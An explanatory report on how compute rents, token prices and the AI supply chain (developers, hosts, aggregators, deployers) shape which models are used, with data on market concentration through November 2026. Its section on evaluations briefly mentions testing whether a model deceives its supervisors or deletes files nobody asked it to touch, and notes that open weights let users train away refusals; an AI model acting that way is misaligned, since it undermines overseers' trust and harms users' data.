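# How compute prices shape which AI models are used and where safety effort matters

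## How AI models are made, run and sold

Compute is the processing capacity, mostly on specialised chips, that companies use to train and run AI models. It is among the industry's largest costs, and its price can change a lot within a year. When it does, people may switch models, which could change where AI safety work does the most good.

When compute is expensive, use may gather on a few frontier models (the most capable ones available at a given date), because a buyer who has to pay a lot for chip time anyway wants the best result from it. Cheap compute may instead spread use over many small models that businesses have adapted to their own tasks. If both claims are true, compute prices also affect where safety effort matters most. When most people use the same four or five models, a tester who finds a flaw in one of them protects a large share of all users. Testing thousands of adapted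 models would cost far more, and the money might be better spent at the companies that run the models or build products on them. Neither claim is obviously true, and judging them requires some knowledge of the AI supply chain.

### What a model is

A trained model is a file of numbers called parameters. Kimi K3, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released for download on 27 July 2026, takes up 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). Training is the long computation that sets the parameters. Software feeds the model vast amounts of text and gradually adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions. Inference is running the finished model to answer a request. Moonshot paid to train K3 once, but someone has to pay for inference on every request.

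Model size is usually measured in parameters. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study of traffic on the model marketplace OpenRouter, sets the upper limit for small models at 15 billion parameters. Moonshot AI's K3 has 2.8 trillion. That total overstates the computation needed for each answer, because K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each piece of text. Its data sheet, *Kimi K3*, gives the active number as 104 billion, under 4% of the total. Whoever runs K3 still has to keep all the parameters in memory, which takes several chips even before the model answers any questions.

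Companies measure and bill use in tokens, pieces of text that average about three-quarters of an English word. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) describes four kinds of token that are counted separately. Prompt tokens are the text a customer sends, and completion tokens are the text the model generates. Completion tokens cost more because the chips can process a prompt in one pass but have to produce an answer step by step. Reasoning tokens are intermediate working that some models generate before they answer, so even a one-line question can result in a large bill. Cached tokens are parts of a prompt that a customer sends repeatedly, and they are cheap because the chips can skip most of the work. Aubakirova and colleagues instead count reasoning tokens as part of completion tokens.

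Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model such as K3. Customers of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, never receive the weights and instead send requests through an API, an interface between programs.

Fine-tuning is further training on narrower data, to suit a model to a task or a user. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) gives the example of companies such as Harvey and Thomson Reuters, which build legal assistants this way. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes in much more detail how Cursor, which makes a code editor, built its model Composer 2. The team compared several existing models on its own tests and picked Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot. It trained K2.5 further on a large body of data that was mostly code, then used reinforcement learning. In this stage, the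 model attempted programming tasks in copies of real Cursor sessions, and the training software adjusted the model's parameters to favour attempts that earned high scores for correct, concise code. K2.5 and Composer 2 belong to the same base model family, which is an original model and everything developers derive from it.

Distillation is training a small model on a larger one's outputs. In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released small models it had trained on answers from its much larger R1. Distillation has also led to accusations of theft. US officials say Moonshot stole from Anthropic's closed model Fable to help create K3, according to Reuters' *China's Moonshot in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing* (2026). Moonshot denies that distillation explains K3's performance and credits changes to the architecture.

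### One request, and who earns from it

Suppose a small firm sells an application that uses Kimi K3, through OpenRouter, to summarise contracts. OpenRouter is an aggregator. Its customers use one account and one API to reach hundreds of models that other companies run. When a user uploads a contract, the application adds its own instructions to the text and sends the whole prompt, perhaps 10,000 tokens, to OpenRouter.

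OpenRouter then picks a host, a company that runs models on its own or rented chips and sells the output. Willison counted seven hosts for K3 on the day Moonshot released the weights. The firm can ask for the cheapest or fastest host, and if one returns an error, OpenRouter sends the request to the next, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. The host's chips process the prompt and generate a summary of, say, 2,000 tokens. The host sends the summary back through OpenRouter and reports the token count, and OpenRouter deducts the cost from the firm's prepaid credit.

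That summary costs six cents at the rates most K3 hosts charged in July 2026, which were $3 per million prompt tokens and $15 per million completion tokens. OpenRouter passes the host's price through unchanged and makes its money from a fee on credit purchases. OpenRouter's *Pricing* lists that fee as 5.5% on the standard plan and 8% on the business plan. The standard fee on six cents is about a third of a cent.

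The host receives the six cents, but it may owe money to both a chip owner and the model's developer. A host that doesn't own its chips rents them, usually by the GPU-hour (one AI chip for one hour). It typically owes the rent whether or not requests arrive, so it depends on keeping the chips busy. Anyone can download K3, and a firm that runs it privately generally owes Moonshot nothing. But under the licence that Willison quotes, a business that sells access to models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if its group revenue exceeds $20 million over twelve months. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope*, a blog post on the release, calls that threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud that resells models has already passed it.

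In August 2026, Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of the revenue they would earn from K3, sources told Reuters. A 30% share of the six-cent summary would be 1.8 cents, leaving the host 4.2 cents for chips, electricity, staff and profit. The talks were at an early stage and could still fail. The companies had not settled how to audit token counts, which matters because a developer on a revenue share has to trust the host's count.

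The application maker comes last in the chain and is the only company the user pays directly. Many application makers charge a subscription. Cursor's plans start at $20 a month, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. When an application maker charges a flat fee but pays for the model by the token, it earns less from a customer the more that customer uses the product.

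Large companies often buy through a cloud instead of an aggregator, and the supply chain can then include more companies than the customer notices. TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) describes a chain in which Moonshot developed the model, the specialist host Fireworks runs the inference, and Microsoft's Foundry platform handles purchasing, identity checks and billing. Cursor also used Fireworks, for both reinforcement learning and inference. Moonshot called this arrangement an authorised commercial partnership in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced.

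The developer of a closed model decides which companies may host it. Anthropic sells Claude on its own platform and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whereas specialist hosts such as Together AI and Groq typically serve only open-weight models, as Demirer and colleagues report. Specialist hosts have still multiplied, with the number of hosts in the OpenRouter data rising from 27 to 90 during 2025. More than 20 hosts compete to serve some of the popular open models.

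These roles often overlap. Google trains models, designs chips, runs a cloud and puts its models in its own applications, so a request to its Gemini app may never leave Google's own systems. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) used software to extract business relationships from more than 13,000 public documents. It found links among about 9,700 organisations, many of them suppliers in one relationship and customers in another. The search started from 36 large model providers and could not detect private deals, so the map is most detailed around well-known companies. It probably has less detail on companies that build applications, because small firms rarely issue press releases.

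### Evaluations, monitoring and safeguards

Safety work on these models takes three main forms, and a company's place in the chain largely determines which of them it can do.

Evaluations test what a model can do and how it tends to behave. Before release, a developer might check whether a model gives useful help with a cyberattack or deceives the people who supervise it. The developer has the best opportunity to test, since it holds the model before anyone else and can retrain it or hold it back. A host can also test a model before listing it, and a deployer (the company that puts the model into an application) can test it on the job it will do. Cursor built a test suite from its own engineers' coding sessions because it found that public benchmarks tracked real usefulness only loosely. That suite measures coding quality, while a safety evaluation of the same product would check other behavior,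 such as whether the model deletes files that nobody asked it to touch.

Monitoring means watching a model in use for signs of misuse or malfunction, and it requires access to the traffic. The host processes every prompt and response, but customers may not want it to keep them. By default, OpenRouter itself records only the time, model and token counts of each request. It sorts hosts' endpoints into three tiers: those that store nothing routinely (with an exception for child sexual abuse material), those that may keep text solely to prevent abuse, and those that may also train on it. Customers can require the strictest tier, which still lets a host scan requests as they pass but prevents it from later searching them for patterns. Hosts can also report abusive accounts to OpenRouter, and they need this channel because the customer's account is usually with OpenRouter rather than the host.

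Safeguards are measures that prevent or limit harm. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, hosts filter inputs and outputs and suspend accounts, and deployers limit what a model can access. Deployers have taken on a larger role as agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, have become more common. Composer 2, for example, can edit files, run commands on a computer and search the web. The application around it determines which files it can open and whether a person must approve a command first, which no developer can decide in advance for every product.

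This division of labour depends on separate companies having some view of one another's work. Open weights can remove that condition, because anyone with enough chips can run K3 without dealing with Moonshot. Such a user is developer, host and deployer at once, and can train away the refusals with no outside company watching the traffic. In a long commercial chain, each company may suppose that another has done the checking. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes intermediaries that sell fine-tuning, monitoring or deployment as separate services, each adding another party to the chain. Cen and colleagues warn that responsibility fragments when many organisations produce a system jointly.

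### Four distinctions that people run together

An AI model can be frontier or not, large or small, closed or open, and general or tuned, and these are four separate questions. People who discuss AI markets often picture two kinds of model, a large, closed, general one at the frontier and a small, open, tuned one some way behind it, but many models fit neither description.

Kimi K3 shows that an open-weight model can be very large and perform close to the frontier. In July 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it third in overall intelligence, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Xinhua is China's state news agency and has an incentive to present Chinese models favourably. Reuters also cites Artificial Analysis, but for the more modest judgement that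 K3 performs about as well as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which is still close to the frontier. Analysts told Reuters that few customers are likely to run K3 on their own machines, so most of its use will probably pass through commercial hosts, much as a closed model's does.

Tuned models are not always small. Composer 2 specializes in programming, but its base model has 1.04 trillion parameters, about seventy times the limit for a small model in the OpenRouter study. Cursor made it by further training an open-weight model, but keeps the result closed and sells it only through its own product. A tuned model can also keep up with general models at the task it is tuned for. Composer 2's successor, Composer 2.5, came third on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents.

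Claude Haiku 4.5 is a closed, general model from Anthropic's cheapest line and was never the company's most capable. It is presumably small, but Anthropic does not publish parameter counts, so outsiders can only infer its size from price and speed. How far it trails the frontier depends on the test. Cursor's researchers note that it scored 73.3% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, against 74.9% for OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5. They attribute the narrow gap to a fault in the benchmark, since broader tests separate the two models clearly.

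Ignoring these distinctions distorts the evidence on compute prices. An analyst who uses open-weight traffic to measure the use of small, tuned models will count every token K3 generates as a sign of dispersal and miss Composer 2.

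## What compute costs, and how token prices can fall while chip rents rise

Compute has several prices, and they don't always move together. In 2026, rents for AI chips rose sharply while the price of a token fell sharply, as Phillips reported in the Axios article *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (2026). To predict whether expensive compute will change which models people use, we therefore need to know which price those people pay.

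### Five prices

Spot rent is the current price of renting a GPU for an hour without a long commitment. Much of this short-term supply is capacity left over after larger deals, according to *The Great GPU Shortage*, a market report by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chips and data centres. Sellers typically set a price for on-demand chips and rarely change it. When demand rises, the chips run out before the price jumps, so the spot price can stay flat during a shortage.

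Most of the money goes through contracts. A contract rent is a price per GPU-hour that a provider and a customer negotiate privately for a fixed term, often with a prepayment. One-year contracts attract ordinary businesses and large buyers who have run short of chips, and SemiAnalysis considers them the most sensitive indicator of a tightening market. Deals of four or five years are mostly with AI labs, which rent tens of thousands of chips at a time. If the market rises, a lab with such a deal keeps paying the old rent, which gives it an advantage over rivals who sign later.

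Opportunity cost is what a chip would earn in its best alternative use. SemiAnalysis' founder, Dylan Patel, put Anthropic's gross margin above 70% in a mid-2026 interview that 张 summarised in *SemiAnalysis最新访谈*. At a 70% margin, every $3 of chip time would bring in $10 of sales if chip time were the only cost of serving customers. If the company takes a chip away from customers for an hour to run an experiment, it loses $10 of sales, unless it can rent another chip for $3. The experiment therefore costs $3 when chips are easy to find, but $10 when every provider has sold out, even if the rent is still $3.

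The price per token is what a host or developer charges its customers. It has to cover the chip time and usually includes a markup, which can grow or shrink without any change in the cost of compute.

Cost per completed task is what the buyer spends to get a piece of work done. A simple version is:

cost per task = (tokens per attempt × price per token + staff time per attempt) ÷ share of attempts that succeed

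The cost per attempt is divided by the success rate because a model that succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average. This assumes someone notices the failures, which also takes work. Suppose one model costs 10 cents per attempt and succeeds a quarter of the time, while another costs 30 cents and succeeds nine times in ten. The model that is cheaper per attempt costs 40 cents per finished task, and the other costs about 33 cents.

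In an illustrative example from Patel, an older model might need 100,000 tokens and ten exchanges with the user to finish a job that a newer one does with 25,000 tokens in a single exchange. The newer model's price per token could then be four times as high for the same total. SemiAnalysis was paying about $5 per million tokens in early 2026, and at that rate the older model's tokens cost 50 cents. If each exchange also takes two minutes from an employee who costs $60 an hour, ten exchanges add $20 and one adds $2. Because staff time can cost far more than the tokens, a buyer who compares only token prices can pick the wrong model.

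Buyers want finished work, so cost per task should decide which model they choose. The strongest model isn't always the best choice on that measure, because if a cheap model already does a job well, a better one has few failures left to remove. Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the corporate-card company Ramp, told Phillips that businesses can use "a fairly cheap model and get a lot of work done". Cost per task is the hardest of the five prices to observe, because it varies by job and depends on the buyer's own staff. Public data mostly cover rents and token prices.

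### The rent rise of 2025 and 2026

Nvidia's H100 was the standard chip for AI work in 2023, and for two years its rent mostly fell. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives an average of $6.62 an hour for the second half of 2023 and $2.79 for July 2025. Most of the industry expected the fall to continue. Nvidia was shipping its new Blackwell generation of chips, which includes the B200 and does the same work at a much lower cost, so customers would presumably abandon the H100 unless its rent dropped. Financial analysts criticised cloud companies for spreading the cost of their chips over six years, arguing that the chips would be worth little well before then.

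One-year contracts show most clearly what happened instead. The table gives SemiAnalysis' H100 prices in dollars per GPU-hour. Each range covers the middle half of the prices in its survey.

| Period | Composite index | On-demand | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2024 | 4.77 | 3.90 | 2.20–2.50 |
| April–June 2025 | 3.34 | 2.50–3.00 | 1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | 2.84 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.45–1.95 |
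| January 2026 | 2.82 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | 2.80 | sold out | 2.00–2.70 |

The midpoint of the one-year range rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, a 38% increase. SemiAnalysis attributes the demand to the rapid adoption of open-weight models, to image and video generation, and above all to agents, which work through many steps and consume tokens continuously. Supply tightened at the same time. Memory chips became several times more expensive within a year, and server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost of the memory. Some cloud companies then delayed or abandoned new clusters. AI labs also renewed the leases on their old H100s, which kept those chips off the market.

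By March, half the providers that SemiAnalysis asked for 64 H100s or H200s (a later version of the H100) had none available. Some customers were subletting parts of their clusters. Others competed to rent B200s from Amazon at $14 an hour each.

The rise was uneven. The B200 reached a record $6.11 on 30 May on the index of Ornn, a firm that tracks GPU rents, and then slipped. TechNews' *輝達 B200 租賃報價回落 Kalshi 交易員：難回前高* (2026), a Taiwanese report that relays CNBC, found that by late June traders on the prediction market Kalshi doubted it would pass that level again. They were too pessimistic about rents. In July, Amazon raised the price of reserving its most powerful Nvidia machines by 20%, an increase the newsletter ARPU cited in reply to claims of a glut. B200 rents climbed another 48% between late August and late November, according to figures in Parekh's *AI* (2026), a newsletter post on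 the rental market. By then even the older H200 had a market rate of $6.53.

The pricing firm Silicon Data publishes daily indexes for several chips. Its *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)*, a page that lists chip rents alongside token prices, put the B200 at $6.94 and the H100 at $3.10 on 21 November 2026. Press reports gave $7.21 and $3.08 for 29 November. The B200's rent had risen 57% from $4.59 a year earlier. The H100's $3.08 is high by 2025 standards but less than half of what SemiAnalysis recorded for late 2023.

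### Why the indexes disagree

On 28 November, a day before that $7.21 reading, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gave an "implied" rent of $9.52 for the same chip. That is about a third higher, too large a difference to come from one day's trading.

Part of the answer is that some indexes measure what sellers ask and others what customers pay. In mid-October 2026, an index of H100 transactions stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median of 36 advertised rates was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Ornn builds its index from actual rental deals. Silicon Data launched its H100 index in May 2025 with 3.5 million price points from rental platforms, which it adjusts to a standard configuration, according to its launch announcement (Silicon Data, 2025).

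The choice of sellers matters even more. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) found H100s priced from $1.38 an hour on small marketplaces to $12.29 at the largest cloud companies. If an index gives 10% of its weight to large clouds at $11 and 90% to small ones at $2.50, the average is $3.35. If large clouds get 30% instead, the average rises to $5.05 with no change in prices. SemiAnalysis deliberately gives the largest clouds more weight in its composite index, but it doesn't publish the exact weights.

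An index can also fail to show a shortage because it covers the wrong kind of rental. In the table above, SemiAnalysis' composite index fell from $2.84 to $2.80 over the months when the price of one-year contracts rose by 38% and on-demand chips sold out. The composite includes some contract data for the H100, but it relies heavily on providers' posted prices, which tend to change only after the contract market has moved. SemiAnalysis also rejects any reading that jumps implausibly far in one step, which protects the index from faulty data but might delay its response to a real jump.

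Two clusters of identical chips can do different amounts of work in an hour because their networks and layouts differ, as The Next Web's *AI compute becomes a tradable commodity on 5 October* explains. Silicon Data sells a performance test that is supposed to correct for this. The index firms also have commercial ties to the market they measure. SemiAnalysis arranges some rentals itself, and Silicon Data's investors include Bank of America and Citi. Neither tie shows that the firms' numbers are wrong, but outsiders can't easily check those numbers because the underlying deals are mostly private.

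Comparing one firm's index reading with another's is therefore risky. Changes within a single index are more reliable, and the B200's rental price rose a great deal over the year on Silicon Data's index.

### What the market expected next

The exchange operator CME planned to open trading in compute futures, based on Silicon Data's indexes, on 5 October 2026. A futures contract fixes a price now for a later date. A host that will need chips in six months can buy futures today, and if rents rise, its gain on the futures offsets the higher rent. The hedge is less effective if the host's chips differ from those the index tracks, so a host whose cluster is slower than the standard one still bears part of the risk.

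Prices for successive future dates form a forward curve, which roughly indicates how long traders expect a shortage to last. Rents on longer contracts provide similar information. Between May and November 2026, B200 spot rents rose 28%, 12-month contract rents 22% and 24-month contract rents 14%, according to Silicon Data figures reported by the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体 in *11月英伟达B200現货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*.

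Suppose all three prices were 100 in May. By November, a one-year contract cost 122 and a two-year contract averaged 114 per year, or 228 in total, which leaves 106 for the second year after subtracting 122 for the first. On this calculation, customers were paying 22% more than in May for the first year of chip use but only 6% more for the second. The 106 is a rough estimate, because the starting prices probably differed and providers may accept less in return for the security of a long contract. But the pattern is consistent with buyers and providers expecting the shortage to ease by about 2028.

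The supply of chips and data centres looked set to grow in 2027. JPMorgan estimated in June that shipments of new AI chips would rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027, according to Parekh. In *Datacenters 2027*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) counted more than 24 gigawatts of data centres in advanced construction and due that year. They had forecast 43 gigawatts for the year, while the investor Brad Gerstner guessed about 25. The sites in advanced construction would nearly reach Gerstner's figure on their own. *Datacenters 2027* also warns that the shortage could move to chips, and some of the new buildings would then have to wait for equipment.

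### Signs of easing in November 2026

In late November SemiAnalysis told clients it saw signs of a broader cooldown in chip rents. Its main example was SpaceX, which rents Nvidia chips to Anthropic, Google and others. SpaceX had cut its rate for small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. Anthropic had also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, and SpaceX was offering them to new tenants from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the market rate.

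The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* also described a "sudden overhang of supply". In the same outlet's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, brokers said some AI start-ups had quietly begun looking for ways out of server leases they no longer needed. On Ornn's index, the B200's rental price was about 9% below its early-November peak, and that of the B300, a more powerful Blackwell chip, was 24% below its mid-October peak.

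A new US rule probably added to the US supply of chips. The US export-control agency, BIS (2026), announced restrictions on remote access to advanced chips in mid-November, and they took effect on the 19th. A data centre now needs a licence to use such chips to provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rule also requires licences for chip exports to several more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, with an exception for many US-owned buyers. SemiAnalysis expects chips that Chinese companies would have used in South-East Asia to end up in the United States. If so, US rents could fall without any increase in the global supply of chips or drop in global demand.

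There was still little evidence of a general fall in rents. SpaceX's new rate of $10 to $12 was well above Silicon Data's B200 index and close to what SpaceX's largest customers already paid. The cut removed a premium that small renters had been paying, but their compute was still expensive. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said that deployments of up to roughly 5,000 chips were getting cheaper while tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). He has an obvious interest in saying this, though it fits the price cuts that SemiAnalysis described. In the week to 28 November, EconoTimes' implied rents rose for the H100, H200 and B200 and fell only for the B300. Silicon Data's B200 index also rose between 21 and 29 November.

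Those readings suggest that demand held up, but posted prices lag when the market falls as well as when it rises. An index that relies on them could stay high for weeks after customers have started to leave. The H200s are a more worrying sign for chip owners. In March, labs were keeping rents high by renewing leases on old chips, but now Anthropic, a large lab, was declining to renew one. It may simply be moving to newer chips, in which case its total demand may not have fallen, but 50,000 H200s still need a new customer. Late November looks like the end of the worst shortage, though compute was still much more expensive than a year before.

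### How tokens get cheaper on expensive chips

A host's cost per token depends on how many tokens it gets out of each hour of chip time:

compute cost per token = rent per hour ÷ tokens per hour

The B200's hourly rent rose 57%, from $4.59 to $7.21. If the chip produced 10 million tokens an hour in November 2025 and 30 million a year later, the cost per million tokens would still fall by about 48%, from 46 cents to 24 cents. The tripling is an illustrative assumption, but with this rise in rent, any increase in throughput above 57% makes tokens cheaper to produce.

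Mixture-of-experts models such as Kimi K3 raise throughput by using less computation per token, and SemiAnalysis notes that large ones run best on Nvidia's newest systems, which connect many chips tightly. Hosts can also raise throughput by improving their software and keeping their chips busy. A chip that works 80% of the time produces twice as many tokens as one that works 40% of the time, for the same rent. High demand can therefore raise rents while lowering the cost of a token, if hosts had idle chips to begin with.

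Token prices can also fall because sellers accept a smaller markup. Parekh compares the 48% rise in B200 rents since late August with a 49% fall in Anthropic's token prices over the same three months. If Anthropic paid market rents, it would have needed about 2.9 times as many tokens from each chip-hour to keep its margin, which is a large increase for one autumn. But it may have accepted a lower margin. If it started with the 70% margin that Patel described, and all its costs were chip rent, $10 of sales would have carried $3 of costs. After the changes, the same tokens would sell for $5.10 and cost $4.44 to serve. The margin would fall to 13%, but the company would still cover its costs without any gain in throughput. Long contracts probably protected Anthropic from much of the rent rise, so its margin would have fallen less. Phillips attributes the fall in token prices to a price war between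 OpenAI and Anthropic and to cheap open models, both of which would reduce markups.

Cheap open models also lower the average token price by taking a larger share of use. Silicon Data's token index, which weights each model's price by how much people use it, fell from $0.79 per million tokens to $0.65 in the week to 21 November 2026. If half of all tokens cost $1.20 per million and half cost $0.40, the average is $0.80. If the expensive share then shrinks to 30%, the average drops to $0.64, even though no seller has changed a price. Silicon Data acknowledges that such shifts move the index. A falling index is therefore weak evidence that cheap tokens cause people to switch to cheaper models, because the switching also lowers the index.

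Phillips goes further and concludes from the divergence that the industry's costs exceed what it can charge and that the gap is growing. That may be true of some companies, but the two price lines can't establish it, because one is in dollars per hour, the other is in dollars per token, and the comparison leaves out how many tokens an hour of chip time produces. Patel also described Anthropic as profitable in the spring of 2026, which doesn't fit the claim, although his account predates the autumn price cuts.

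Chips can therefore be scarce while tokens are cheap, as happened in November 2026. A small company that bought AI through an API got more tokens for its money than ever, but renting B200s to fine-tune and run its own model would have cost it far more per chip than a year earlier. So a claim that "scarcity" or "abundance" of compute changes which models people use has to specify whether it means the price of tokens or the price of chips.

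## How concentrated AI use is, by tokens, spending and users

In one week of late November 2026, open-weight models processed 78% of the tokens on OpenRouter, but closed models received nearly three-quarters of the spending, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). Which models dominate AI use therefore depends on whether one counts tokens or spending, and counting users could give a third answer.

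### Four ways to count a share

A model's token share is the percentage of all tokens in the market that it processes. Agents use most of the tokens because they resend their earlier instructions, files and results to the model at every step. In October 2026, the average agent request on OpenRouter contained 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a person's request. In November, agents accounted for 79% of tokens but 21% of requests. OpenRouter infers which customers are agents from behaviour such as the time between requests, so a person may be closely supervising some of them.

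A spending share is a share of the money customers pay, so it gives expensive models more weight. A user share counts each person or firm once, however much they use. Suppose 100 people in an office each send 2,000 tokens a day to a chatbot, while one programmer runs an agent that uses 50 million tokens a day on a different model. The chatbot has 99% of the users, but the agent's model has more than 99% of the tokens.

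A task share would count finished jobs, which is probably what most people mean when they ask how much work a model does, but it is the hardest share to measure. Counting requests is a poor substitute because an agent's conversation with a model averages 112 turns. Researchers instead sort traffic into types of work, such as programming or translation, and calculate token shares within each type.

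### The concentration index

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares. If four firms have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a market, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is about 3.3 for an index of 3,000.

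The same purchases can produce very different index values depending on whether market share is measured by tokens or by spending. Suppose one closed model sells 25 million tokens at $10 per million, and five open models sell 15 million tokens each at $1 per million. By tokens, the closed model has 25% of the market and each open model has 15%. The index is 1,750, about the same as for six equal firms. By spending, the closed model has $250 out of $325, or 77%, and each open model has less than 5%. The index is about 6,000, higher than for two equal firms.

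### What buyers chose in 2025

The tenfold price gap in that example is realistic. Demirer and colleagues compared the prices of open and closed models, holding constant benchmark scores, age, developer and a few technical features. They found that open models cost 87% less, which they round to 90% in their abstract.

Their working paper of December 2025 uses public data from OpenRouter and a set of Microsoft Azure records. OpenRouter lists nearly every model that developers can buy through an API. Its customers are disproportionately start-ups and app developers, and programming accounted for nearly half of recent tokens. The Azure records show which models each firm used on each day between July 2023 and June 2025. Azure's model service is much bigger, processing about 100 trillion tokens in the second quarter of 2025, roughly what OpenRouter handled in the whole year. But most of its customers'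 use went to OpenAI models, so the records are of little use for studying competition between developers. The version that Demirer and colleagues published in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2026 has three of the four authors and uses only the OpenRouter data.

Despite the discount on open models, closed models still processed most tokens in 2025. The working paper's introduction puts the open share "consistently below 30%", but its chart shows the share rising from about 25% in January to 45% in August, then falling back to 25% by December. Demirer and colleagues attribute the fall to new closed models from Elon Musk's company xAI, especially Grok Code Fast 1. Aubakirova and colleagues note that xAI gave away some of its models for part of that period, which may explain some of the decline.

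Many buyers paid ten times as much for a model with the same benchmark score. Demirer and colleagues suggest that benchmarks may miss real differences in quality, or that buyers may distrust open models because of weaker brands, privacy worries or poor customer support. Both explanations are plausible, and the data can't separate them.

In December 2025, 90% of tokens went to models that scored about 0.6 or less on an index of benchmark results from Artificial Analysis, while the best model scored above 0.7. Buyers' choices depended on the work, with models used for programming averaging 0.51 and those used for translation 0.32. This is evidence that buyers don't all choose the best model available. But it comes from a year when chip rents were mostly falling or low, so it doesn't show what the same buyers would have done if compute had been expensive.

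The leading models also changed quickly. The ten most popular models in December 2025 had about 60% of OpenRouter's tokens. The same ten had about 30% in September, and none of them existed in February. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led at some point during the year, and the leading developer always had between 25% and 50% of tokens.

Some of this turnover was customers moving to the next version of the same product. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, and rival models lost almost no traffic. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a cheap and fast Google model released the same month, seems to have attracted new use instead of taking it from existing models.

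Concentration was high within most types of work. The index was close to 8,000 for translation and between 3,000 and 5,000 for programming, health and marketing. It was much lower for all work together, because different models led in different fields. If one model has 90% of translation and 10% of programming, and another has the reverse, the index is 8,200 in each field. If the two fields are the same size, each model has half of the combined market, and the combined index is only 5,000. The overall index can therefore make the market look more competitive than it is for someone who needs a model for one type of work.

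### How many models one firm uses

Every month, more than half of the firms in the Azure data used only one model. The share using several models rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to nearly 50% in mid-2025, but one model still accounted for over 90% of use at most of those firms. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the firms were mostly experimenting with other models and rarely assigned different tasks to different models.

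More recent data from Vercel, which hosts web applications and routes their AI requests to models through its AI Gateway, appear to conflict with this. Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026), which covers traffic through May 2026, found that applications with few requests mostly used one model, but most of those with over a million requests used 11 or more.

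Both findings can be true. The Azure calculation gives small and large firms equal weight, whereas the Vercel figure covers only the heaviest users. Azure also had few alternatives to OpenAI's models during the study, while people who choose a gateway probably want access to several models. Vercel's figure shows that large customers can switch easily, but an application that uses 11 models might still send 90% of its tokens to one of them.

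### What happens to use when prices fall

A price elasticity is the percentage change in the amount people buy for each 1% change in price. Demirer and colleagues estimated it from the prices that different hosts charge for the same open model. Because the model is the same, its quality can't explain why a host sells more tokens on days when it is cheaper than the others. Their two main estimates were −1.08 and −1.11. At −1.11, a 10% price cut would increase the number of tokens a host sells by about 12% and its revenue by about 1%.

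This number matters for the Jevons paradox. The economist William Stanley Jevons argued in the 19th century that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's coal consumption, because people would find so many new uses for cheaper power. Some people similarly expect cheaper AI tokens to increase total spending on compute. In a simple market where price equals cost, this happens only if the elasticity of total demand is more negative than −1.

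The estimates only just exceed that threshold, and they measure demand for one host's tokens. A host that cuts its price gains many of its new customers from other hosts and models, which adds nothing to total use. Total demand must therefore respond less to price than demand for a single host does, so its elasticity is probably weaker than −1. That is why Demirer and colleagues see little Jevons effect in the short run. Even the host-level estimates may overstate how much customers themselves respond to price, because OpenRouter's software automatically favours cheap hosts when a customer doesn't pick one.

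Aubakirova and colleagues found a much weaker relationship between price and use when they compared different models. A 10% lower price went with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. This comparison doesn't show how customers respond to a price cut, because better models tend to cost more and also attract more use, which hides much of the effect of price.

Over a longer period, spending has risen as tokens have become cheaper. Between early January and late November 2026, the average price per token on OpenRouter fell by 84%, paid tokens rose 52-fold and spending rose 8.4-fold. The elasticity would be stronger than −2 if the lower price had caused all the growth in tokens, but it clearly didn't, because agents also became much more capable during the year and new customers arrived. Since early October, spending has grown more slowly than token use. Demirer and colleagues had said that price could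 have a larger effect in the long run, because firms need time to decide where to use AI, and the 2026 figures are compatible with that.

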